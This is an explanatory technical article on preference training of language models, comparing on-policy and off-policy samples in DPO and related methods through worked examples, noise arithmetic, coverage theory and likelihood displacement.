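# On-policy and off-policy samples in preference training: when a model's own outputs should count as rejected

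## Background: what a rejected sample does in preference training

Preference training adjusts a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. It uses many thousands of preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the likelihood of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Developers usually do this after the model has learned from a large general corpus to produce fluent text or plausible images. By then the model can do many things, only some of which people want.

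Researchers call the model a policy, a word from reinforcement learning. Here it means the model's probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. An output, or sample, is on-policy if the current version of the model generated it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person, another model, or a fixed dataset.

A user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A person has written an answer that says to blot the stain, cover it with salt, and rinse it in cold water. The model's answer says to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, and dab on washing-up liquid mixed with hydrogen peroxide, after testing the mixture on an inside seam. A developer who trusts human writing more than machine writing labels the model's answer rejected without reading it. If the model's answer is worse, training lowers the likelihood of a mistake the model actually makes. If it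 is as good or better, the pair is mislabelled, and training moves the model away from a good answer. The loss function determines how strong this effect is and how it combines with the effects of thousands of other pairs.

### From imitation to preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would use only the human answer. A language model generates an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the likelihood of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. SFT changes the model's parameters to raise that likelihood for each example in a fixed dataset. The objective has no term for the model's own answer about the peroxide, though that answer may become less likely because probabilities must sum to one.

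Learning from a comparison takes a rule that connects labels to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output y a hidden number, its reward R(y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( R(A) − R(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

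Before 2023 the standard route from such comparisons to a better model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sampled pairs of answers from a model that had gone through SFT, asked people which they preferred, fitted a separate reward model to the replies, and then trained the policy to score highly on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of that last step as maximising the average, over outputs y that the policy π generates, of

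R(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference, and β controls how strongly that drift is penalized. A reward model is reliable only for outputs like those in its training data, and the penalty helps keep the policy close to such outputs. Without it, the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

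Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model with some algebra. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, an output with one more unit of reward than another gains on it by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, compared with where the two stood under the reference model. With β = 1 the factor is only 2.7. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Computing Z is hopeless in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers, but both answers to a prompt share the same Z and it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains is the implicit reward, which one can compute for any policy:

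r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

DPO trains the policy so that these implicit rewards make the observed labels probable:

DPO loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, use the same formulas for language models and for diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. The loss does not depend on who produced either output. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage of DPO because it allows training on another model's answers. They also note, as a weakness, that no theorem links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

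### The size and direction of one update

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against its gradient. For a single pair, that means a step in the direction of

β · σ( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) · [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

where ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-likelihood of y fastest. The factor β scales every step alike. The square bracket sets the direction. Its term for the chosen output is exactly an SFT step. Its term for the rejected output, the negative gradient, lowers that output's likelihood, and SFT has no counterpart to it. Both terms act on the same parameters and the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so the chosen output can itself lose likelihood during training, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement.

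The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is the probability, given the policy's current implicit rewards, that the rejected output is better and the label is wrong. The step is therefore large when those rewards strongly favor the rejected output. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

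The following example uses β = 0.1. The log-ratio of an output is log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), so a log-ratio of +2 means the output is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and −3 means it is about a twentieth as likely.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| −2 | +3 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 |
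| −20 | +30 | −5 | 0.993 |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight falls as the policy moves toward its label and rises as the policy moves away from it. The differences in weight are small near a margin of 0, but a pair with a margin of −5 has almost 150 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 5.

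This design is sensible when the labels are right, since it focuses training on what the model has not yet learned. But suppose the wine-stain pair is mislabelled, and other pairs in the dataset have made warnings and extra steps more likely. The log-ratio of the model's careful answer rises to +3, that of the blunter human answer falls to −2, and the pair's weight rises to 0.62. DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the policy ranks against their labels, and its gradient does not distinguish the pairs that are hard to learn from those that are mislabelled.

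"Ranks" has a narrow meaning here, however, because the weight depends on how the two answers' likelihoods have changed since the reference model, not on which answer the model is more likely to write. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected answer a log-likelihood 30 higher than the chosen one, and training has closed 20 of that gap. The margin is 2 and the weight has fallen to 0.12, although the rejected answer's log-likelihood is still 10 higher. This fits the finding of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that DPO rarely reverses the order in which a model ranks two answers by likelihood. Reference models start out with many pairs in the wrong order. For many leading models, the share of pairs in the right order was 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect optimisation of the objective would give. A strong gradient on a misranked pair therefore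 may not flip the ranking, and a mislabelled pair may do less damage than its weight suggests.

### What a share of wrong labels costs

One bad pair matters little. For a whole dataset, the arithmetic is simplest at the first step, when all weights equal 0.5. Assume that the pairs are otherwise alike, so that a correctly labelled pair contributes a pull g towards better answers. A mislabelled pair has its outputs swapped and contributes −g. If a share e of the pairs is mislabelled, the average pull is

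(1 − e) · g − e · g = (1 − 2e) · g

When 30% of the pairs are bad (e = 0.3), they cancel another 30% that are good, so only 40% of the training signal remains. At e = 0.5 the signal is zero, and above that training moves the model in the wrong direction.

The weights make things worse after the first step. Suppose the correct majority has brought the good pairs to a margin of 0.5, and the mislabelled pairs, being alike, to −0.5. With e = 0.3 the remaining pull is 0.7 × 0.38 − 0.3 × 0.62, about 0.08, against 0.38 for a clean dataset. The surviving share has fallen from 40% to about 21%. It reaches zero at a margin of 0.85, where the policy's implicit rewards put the better answer ahead with a probability of exactly 70%. In other words, DPO treats labels that are wrong 30% of the time as evidence of a mild preference and stops there, whereas clean labels would keep pushing the margin up indefinitely.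 (A large network can escape this balance by memorising individual pairs, wrong ones included.)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a loss that corrects for random label flips at a known rate e. Its bound on the estimation error grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − 2e), so reaching a given quality takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. At e = 0.3, that is 6.25 times as many as DPO would need with clean labels.

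They also tested this with GPT-2 large, a small language model by current standards, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 10,000 clean training pairs, DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99. With 40% of the labels flipped, the mean was 0.93 after 200 steps, fell to 0.72 after 400, and settled at 0.88 from step 600 onwards. By the calculation above, only a fifth of the pull was left at the start, but that was enough to make most reviews positive. The standard deviation around the final mean was 0.32, about what one would see if one review in eight were plainly negative. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also reports that DPO is weak against flipped pairs, and adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts.

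These flips were random, which limits how far the result applies to a developer who rejects every model-written answer. That developer's errors depend on the prompt and are more common where the model is good. The average error rate e over the dataset may look harmless even when e exceeds 0.5 on the prompts the model handles best, and on those prompts training pushes the model toward worse answers. If the rule stays the same, e also rises as the model improves.

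### Who wrote the sample, when, and who labelled it

Papers on this subject often conflate three facts about a sample: who generated it, whether new samples are collected during training, and who supplied the label. On-policy and off-policy refer to the first, and online and offline to the second. In an offline run, developers finish collecting the dataset before the first update. An online run adds outputs from intermediate versions of the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, warn against equating online with on-policy. They classify training runs by F, the number of rounds of collecting and labelling in T update steps. A run is offline if F = 1 and online if F is higher, but it counts as on-policy learning only if F = T, with new pairs at every step.

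An offline dataset can still consist of the model's own outputs. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, developers sample both answers from the reference model, which is also the policy at step zero. Those samples are strictly on-policy only for the first update. After that, they are samples from a checkpoint, a saved earlier version of the model, and lie somewhere between on-policy and off-policy. Their position depends more on how much the policy has changed since the checkpoint than on how many steps it has taken.

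Lanchantin and colleagues describe the same range with a second scale, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates the samples. Offline training has s = ∞ and fully online training has s = 1. They also test values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. Iterative DPO, which Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) derived from ordinary DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, also falls between offline and fully online training. Developers train on a whole set of pairs, generate new outputs with the resulting model, have them labelled and start again. In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, one pass over the data took 32 steps, so iterative DPO with one pass per round would correspond to s = 32. Asynchronous systems, which keep generating samples while the model trains, are also intermediate. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) classes one of them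 as online but off-policy because it learns from stale samples.

Papers use "off-policy" more loosely than these scales suggest. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean training on a static dataset without further sampling, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls the data of ordinary DPO "purely offline and off-policy". The static answers of Sun and colleagues come from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, whereas the offline runs of Lanchantin and colleagues use answers the model itself generated before training began. An advantage for fresh samples is therefore an advantage over answers from other sources in the first study, and over the model's own earlier answers in the second.

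New samples also need new labels, which can confound a comparison. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, keep the loss function fixed and vary the source of the answers. Because the dataset has no labels for the answers generated in online runs, they train a preference model on the same pairs used in the offline runs and use it to label the new answers. Sun and colleagues go further and relabel every pair, whatever its source, with a single preference model, PairRM.

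Other labellers are possible. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, a program checks each final answer against the known solution. The chosen output is a random correct attempt by the model, and the rejected output is a random incorrect one. Training skips any prompt on which the attempts are all correct or all incorrect. No such program exists for open-ended questions. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two answers and a separate language model picks the better one. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) contrasts this with self-rewarding models, which grade their own answers. Self-play fine-tuning uses no judge and always treats the dataset's output as chosen and the model's own as rejected.

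The answer about hydrogen peroxide is on-policy under all of these arrangements, as long as the current model has just written it. A judge that compares it with the human answer may well label it chosen, but self-play fine-tuning labels it rejected whatever its quality.

To see which arrangement produces the better chatbot, researchers often use the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 fixed instructions. For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates the probability that it prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges favour long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) uses a regression to estimate the effect of length and then sets that effect to zero. This raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

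## Controlled comparisons: what on-policy samples add

Much of the case for on-policy data rests on two studies from the spring of 2024 that compare training runs differing in little besides the method or the source of the samples. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines when on-policy samples help and what the negative gradient adds on its own. Tang and colleagues show that online training does better than offline training and then test five explanations for why.

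### When fresh samples help

Tajwar and colleagues sort training methods by whether they train on outputs of the current policy and whether they have a negative gradient, which lowers the likelihood of some outputs. Offline DPO has only the negative gradient. On-policy reward-weighted regression (RWR), which fine-tunes a model on its own outputs and gives the high-scoring ones more weight, has only on-policy sampling. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has both, since it trains a model on its own outputs and lowers the likelihood of those that score below average.

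Their simplest task is a bandit problem, in which each episode ends after the policy gives one answer and receives a reward. The prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the answer is ten tokens long. The experimenters know the reward function exactly, so errors in a reward model cannot affect the results. They use two versions of the reward, one that peaks at tokens the starting policy rarely produces and one that peaks roughly where the starting policy already puts most of its probability.

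They then hold the total number of samples fixed and vary how many the policy draws at a time. A large batch goes stale because the policy keeps changing as it trains on the batch. Small, frequent batches did better under both rewards, but staleness did much less harm when the starting policy already favoured the good answers.

The same pattern appears in language models that Tajwar and colleagues train to write answers of a certain length. In the "Min Length" task, shorter answers are better and the ideal answer has no tokens, which is far from what the starting model writes. In "Mode Length", the ideal is 203 tokens, the average in the dataset. "Skew Length" also rewards short answers, but the experimenters truncated 95% of the answers in the preference data, so the data overlap little with what the starting model writes. A reward model fitted to the preference pairs scores the fresh samples.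 With PPO, smaller batches shortened the answers faster in Min Length and gave a larger advantage in Skew Length. Batch size made no real difference in Mode Length.

Real preference data probably resemble Min Length more than Mode Length. Human and AI judges tend to favour answers much longer than those in the data a model learned from, so the best-rated answers are quite different from its usual output. On AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for preference training, Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and again got a higher reward with fresher samples.

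Some algorithms need fresher samples than others. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because it excludes samples whose likelihood has changed too much since the model generated them. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples has no such safeguard, and although a second pass helped, many more hurt performance.

### What the negative gradient adds

Tajwar and colleagues dropped on-policy sampling to isolate the effect of the negative gradient. In the bandit task, they fine-tuned one policy on the best of several stored answers, and a second policy the same way but with an added term that lowers the likelihood of the worse answers. The added term made a large difference, bringing the result level with that of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that moves the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target instead of widening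 it without limit.

In the length tasks, offline DPO clearly beat SFT on the chosen answers in Min Length and Skew Length, and tied with it in Mode Length. It also beat SFT on real preference data from AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. However, fine-tuning on the best answers beat IPO when answers were one token long and the reward peaked where the policy's probability was already concentrated. Imitating good answers is enough when there are few possible answers and the model already gives high probability to the good ones.

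The following results combine the two properties. The last two columns give the average answer length in tokens, so lower is better.

| Method | On-policy samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward, rare good answers | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | no | yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | yes | no | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
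| On-policy DPO or IPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On-policy DPO or IPO is best or tied for best in every column. In Min Length, it also converged faster, taking 0.4 hours against 1.3 hours for offline DPO, even though it had to generate its own samples.

Elsewhere in the table, offline DPO, which uses no fresh samples, finished ahead of PPO and RWR on both length tasks, so on-policy sampling does not make up for a weaker loss function. Some of the differences are too noisy to rank. The reported spread is 14.0 around offline DPO's 11.8 tokens and 25.4 around PPO's 20.5. In their preprint's abstract, Tajwar and colleagues claimed that methods with on-policy sampling *or* a negative gradient do better. They changed "or" to "and" in the version published at the ICML conference, which fits the table somewhat better.

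### Mode-seeking and mass-covering, with three answers

To explain why the two ingredients help in the same circumstances, Tajwar and colleagues start from the fact that the KL divergence is not symmetric. Let q be the target policy, which preference training would ideally reach, and p the current policy. SFT on good answers minimises KL(q‖p), which is large when p gives little probability to something that is likely under q. Researchers call this objective mass-covering because it pushes p to cover everything in q. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises KL(p‖q), which is large when p puts probability where q has little. This objective is called mode-seeking because p can lower it quickly by concentrating on some of the good answers and giving little probability to others.

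For a policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately, one gradient step with learning rate η changes log p(y) by

mass-covering: η · ( q(y) − p(y) ) + constant

mode-seeking: η · p(y) · [ log( q(y) / p(y) ) + KL(p‖q) ] + constant

Suppose there are only three answers to the question about the wine stain. Answer A ruins the shirt, while B and C are equally good. The target gives A 2% and the other two 49% each. The model currently writes A 70% of the time, B 25%, and C 5%. With η = 1, the formulas give these probabilities:

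| | A (bad) | B (good) | C (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Mass-covering, 1 step | 47% | 42% | 10% |
| Mode-seeking, 1 step | 32% | 61% | 7% |
| Mass-covering, 2 steps | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Mode-seeking, 2 steps | 15% | 77% | 8% |
| Mass-covering, 5 steps | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Mode-seeking, 5 steps | 9% | 76% | 15% |

After two steps, the mode-seeking policy gives a good answer 85% of the time and the mass-covering policy 67%. The difference comes from the factor p(y) in the second formula. An on-policy learner trains on each answer as often as it generates it, so it corrects its most common mistake most strongly and reinforces the good answer it already tends to give. The drawback is less variety, since C is as good as B but gains little. Both policies would eventually reach the target, but developers usually stop training well before that.

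Offline DPO does not minimise KL(p‖q), so its link to mode-seeking needs a separate argument. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for any model, some choice of rejected answers makes the negative gradient widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers faster than SFT would. This does not show that every choice of rejected answers has that effect, and it gives no reason to expect good results from rejecting C.

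### Five explanations of the online advantage

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained T5 models with 770 million parameters using the IPO loss. They treated a preference model with 11 billion parameters as the ground truth, using it to relabel the original pairs and later to judge the finished policies. The online runs had no access to this model during training. Their labels came from a proxy preference model with 770 million parameters, trained on the same pairs as the offline runs. Because the online runs used no extra preference data, their advantage is more surprising than it would be in, say, a game with a known score.

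The experiments compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, on datasets for summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness, and general chat. Online policies generally won more often at a given divergence and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain it, since those runs covered a range of learning rates, regularisation strengths, and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting. Both kinds of run got worse when training went on too long.

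Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it encounters a wider range of answers. They saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. Without the shuffling, this would reproduce the online run exactly. The new policy did little better than the ordinary offline one, except on the chat dataset, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm, which fits Tajwar and colleagues' finding that slightly stale samples are tolerable.

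Better answers did not help much either. Both answers in each pair came from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and the 11-billion-parameter model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. Presumably the model learned fine distinctions between answers that the SFT model would rarely write.

Changing the loss function had a larger effect. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer of each pair, which has no negative gradient. Online training still beat ordinary offline training, again except on the chat data, but the shuffled online data now worked about as well as the online run. So the order of the samples, which mattered for the contrastive loss, hardly mattered for imitation. One possible explanation is that copying a good answer helps at any point in training, whereas lowering the likelihood of a mistake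 helps mainly while the model still makes it. The experiment does not test this directly, but if it is right, it is more important for the rejected sample to come from the current model than for the preferred one.

Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data closed faster on two of three datasets. Tang and colleagues did not use the strongest models of their time, and Sun and colleagues have since found models for which on-policy data did worse.

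Finally, Tang and colleagues built pairs from different stages of an online run, with the 11-billion-parameter model again supplying the labels. When they paired answers from the policy at step 800 with answers from the policy at step 4,000, the two answers differed greatly in quality, but the pairs worked poorly. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT policy, where offline training starts, worked much better. Neither high quality nor a clear contrast was enough when both answers came from a later stage than the policy being trained had reached.

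### Good at ranking, worse at writing

The results did not support the remaining explanation, that offline policies are poor judges of which answer is better. Any policy can be used as a judge by checking which of two answers has the higher implicit reward. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies classified slightly less than 50% of the same pairs correctly, yet wrote better answers. Across the offline runs, classification accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the writing.

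Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 1%. Training cuts the better one to 0.1% and the worse one to 0.001%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, but it almost never writes either answer. Its outputs now depend on where the other 1.9% of probability went, which the loss on this pair does not measure. An online policy would soon sample some of those other answers, and a judge would label them.

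Tang and colleagues also checked whether policies could rank pairs of their own samples. None of the policies, including the online ones, did significantly better than chance. This matters for any plan to use a policy's implicit reward to choose which of its own answers to reject, because labels at chance level would give no training signal on average.

### Why offline contrastive training needs more coverage

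Theorists describe the gaps in a dataset with a quantity called coverage. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the source of the data produces output y for prompt x. The source covers a policy π well if the ratio

π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

is not very large for any prompt and output. A ratio of 1,000 means that the policy writes some answer a thousand times as often as the data source does, so the data contain little evidence about it.

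*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of this condition, taking the reference model as the source of the data. Global coverage requires a single bound C on the ratio for every possible policy. For any answer y, some possible policy always gives y, so C must be at least 1/μ(y), including for the rarest answer. A 50-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 10% requires C to be at least 10^50. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Its constant is never larger than the global one and can be far smaller.

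They prove that the shortfall from the best achievable policy is at most proportional to C · √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data. C is the global constant for DPO, but the local constant is enough for RLHF.

The proof that DPO cannot succeed with less uses three answers. The reference model can produce the first two but gives the third zero probability. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for the first two that are both 0.1 too low. The difference between them is still exactly right, so the error does not affect the DPO loss. But with β = 0.1, each of the two answers gets only e^(−1), or 37%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 63% goes to the third answer, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

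RLHF avoids this because it estimates the KL penalty on samples from the current policy. A policy that started to write the third answer would incur the penalty at once. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the final policy's divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β. Ordinary DPO lacks this check because it measures log-ratios only on the answers in its dataset.

The proof shows that a bad policy can fit the data well, so DPO isn't guaranteed to avoid one, but it doesn't show that DPO will find one. A real language model gives every answer some probability and uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on two answers also affects the third. Song and colleagues show that this sharing can even let DPO raise the likelihood of a good answer that is missing from the data.

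It does suggest a remedy, and Song and colleagues tested it. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), runs DPO on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49.0 instead of 69.0. On AlpacaEval 2, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate was 30.7% against 28.4%. (PPO still had a higher win rate on summarisation, at greater cost.)

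HyPO is relevant here because its fresh samples are unlabelled. The penalty lowers a sample's probability if it has become more likely than under the reference model and raises it if it has become less likely. An answer about hydrogen peroxide that the model writes no more often than before incurs almost no penalty, whether or not a human wrote a better one. Unlabelled samples from the model can therefore be useful in training without being the rejected half of a pair.

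### How coverage improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the dataset. In on-policy training, however, the source of the data changes every round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, studies the effects of this change.

The setting is a simplified language model. Each answer has a list of numerical features φ, and the policy is

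π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) )

where π_0 is the starting policy and θ contains one adjustable weight per feature. A comparison is informative only about features in which the two answers differ. If both answers advise cold water, the label gives no information about whether people like that advice. The paper therefore measures coverage by how much the features vary between a policy's answers to the same prompt. A policy covers the target with constant C if, in every direction of feature space, the variance under the target is at most C times the variance under the policy.

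The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some θ within a known distance R of the starting point reproduces the target policy exactly. It also assumes that the target's own answers vary in every feature direction, and that the worst coverage constant C(r) among policies within distance r of the target grows with r in a reasonably regular way. The labels must come from an oracle that prefers one answer to another with exactly the true Bradley-Terry probability.

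In each round, the policy generates n pairs, the oracle labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. If the old policy was within distance r of the target, then with high probability the new distance r′ satisfies

r′² ≤ (constant / n) · C(r)

A smaller r improves coverage, so the next batch is more informative and reduces r further. To see how quickly r shrinks, take the paper's crude bound C(r) = e^(2r), start at a distance of r = 3, and let constant/n equal 0.01. An offline learner keeps drawing from the starting policy, so its distance shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

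| Batches used | Distance, on-policy | Distance, offline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

By this calculation, the offline learner would need about 315 batches to get as close as the on-policy learner does with five. The on-policy column levels off at about 0.11. The exponential convergence described in the abstract is in the number of rounds, and it stops at a floor that depends on the batch size. To reach a distance ε, offline DPO needs on the order of C(R)/ε² samples in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C(R) · log(R/ε), whichever is larger. It avoids multiplying the coverage constant C(R) by 1/ε², but it still needs more samples for more precision.

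Fresh sampling also does not make up for a bad starting policy. The first batch comes from that policy in either case, and it must contain roughly C(R) pairs before the theorem applies. If the starting model almost never writes anything good, fresh sampling does not help until a good answer appears by chance. The paper proposes to remove this dependence by drawing half of the samples from a fixed distribution that spreads them over informative comparisons. In theory two rounds are then enough, though the distribution must be computed separately for every prompt.

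*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* replaces the oracle with reward models in its experiments. On summarisation, a small Pythia model trained on-policy for five rounds kept its advantage over a copy that made five passes over the first round's data. The copy stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. Both models trained on self-generated answers, so the experiment compares new samples with old ones, not the model's own samples with those from another source.

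A larger test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and prompts from UltraFeedback. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 45.4%, so off-policy training achieved about 70% of the on-policy gain. Off-policy training scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.2 against 55.5), and on ARC, a set of science questions (65.6 against 64.5). The on-policy advantage in this test was moderate, much smaller than the factor of 60 in the worked example.

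The theory also doesn't fit well with Tang and colleagues' results on shuffled data. In the simplified model, DPO finds the best θ for whatever data it has, regardless of the order of the pairs. Shuffled data from an online run should therefore be about as good as the run itself, since they include all the informative late samples. This held for imitation but mostly not for the contrastive loss. Coverage probably explains part of the gap, and the rest seems to come from how a network of limited size changes over a sequence of updates. Shuffling had a smaller effect in larger models on two of three datasets, which is consistent with network size playing a role.

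### Where the labels came from

None of these experiments labeled answers as chosen or rejected according to who wrote them. The bandit tasks had a known reward. Tajwar and colleagues scored their language models' fresh samples with a learned reward model, Tang and colleagues used their proxy, and the 2026 experiments used two public reward models. Tang and colleagues' proxy agreed with the 11-billion-parameter model on 70% to 90% of its training pairs. It became less accurate on fresh samples as the policy moved away from the original data, but remained more accurate than the policies themselves.

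More importantly, in on-policy DPO as these studies run it, the model writes both answers in a pair, so half of the self-generated samples are chosen. A developer who rejects every answer the model wrote could not label such a pair and would have to bring in a chosen answer from outside. The chosen answer would then be off-policy, and the label would no longer depend on a judgement of quality. The studies measured gains for fresh samples with informative labels, and those gains do not carry over to a peroxide answer that a developer rejects unread. The coverage theorem does not justify rejecting it unread either, because a policy trained on an oracle's labels converges to that oracle's preferences, whether or not they are right.

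## How lowering a rejected answer can lower good answers too

A developer who read the model's answers before rejecting them would catch the mislabelled pairs, but correctly labelled pairs can also do harm. Suppose a careful judge correctly decides that the human answer about the wine stain is better than the model's. DPO can still make the model less likely than before training to write the human answer, and more likely to write something worse than either answer.

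The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers lose probability. It does not determine where that probability goes.

### A model with one shared parameter

A language model gives every option a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a model could adjust each answer's score separately, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount, and leave the others unchanged. The chosen answer's probability would then always rise. But real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so an update on two answers also changes the scores of many others.

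As an extreme case, take a model that scores an answer by multiplying its number of steps by w, the model's only adjustable parameter. The human answer has three steps (blot, salt, rinse) and the model's has four (blot, rinse, test a seam, dab on the peroxide mixture). A third answer has one step, a hot wash, which sets the stain. Training on the preference pair can raise the human answer's score relative to the model's only by lowering w, so every update lowers it. Lowering w by 1 takes 3 off the human answer's score, 4 off the model's, and 1 off the hot wash's.

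| w lowered by | Human answer (chosen) | Model's answer (rejected) | Hot wash | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 39% | 29% | 0.668 |
| 1 | 24% | 18% | 59% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 93% | 0.598 |

The loss improves with each row of the table. The probability of the human answer rises a little at first and then mostly disappears, because a preference for fewer steps favours the hot wash more than the human answer. A network with billions of parameters can learn finer distinctions than this, but it has the same problem whenever training on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers favours a third answer more than the chosen one.

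### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen outputs in the dataset. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to outputs that are about as good, such as a rewording of the chosen answer, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

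Earlier papers had attributed the drop in good answers' probability to limited model capacity, interference between many pairs or tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model would say a given statement, with answers one token long. After a round of SFT, they ran 100 DPO steps on a single random prompt in each run.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but this was harmless because the probability went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Preferred answers also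 lost probability in models that had skipped the SFT round.

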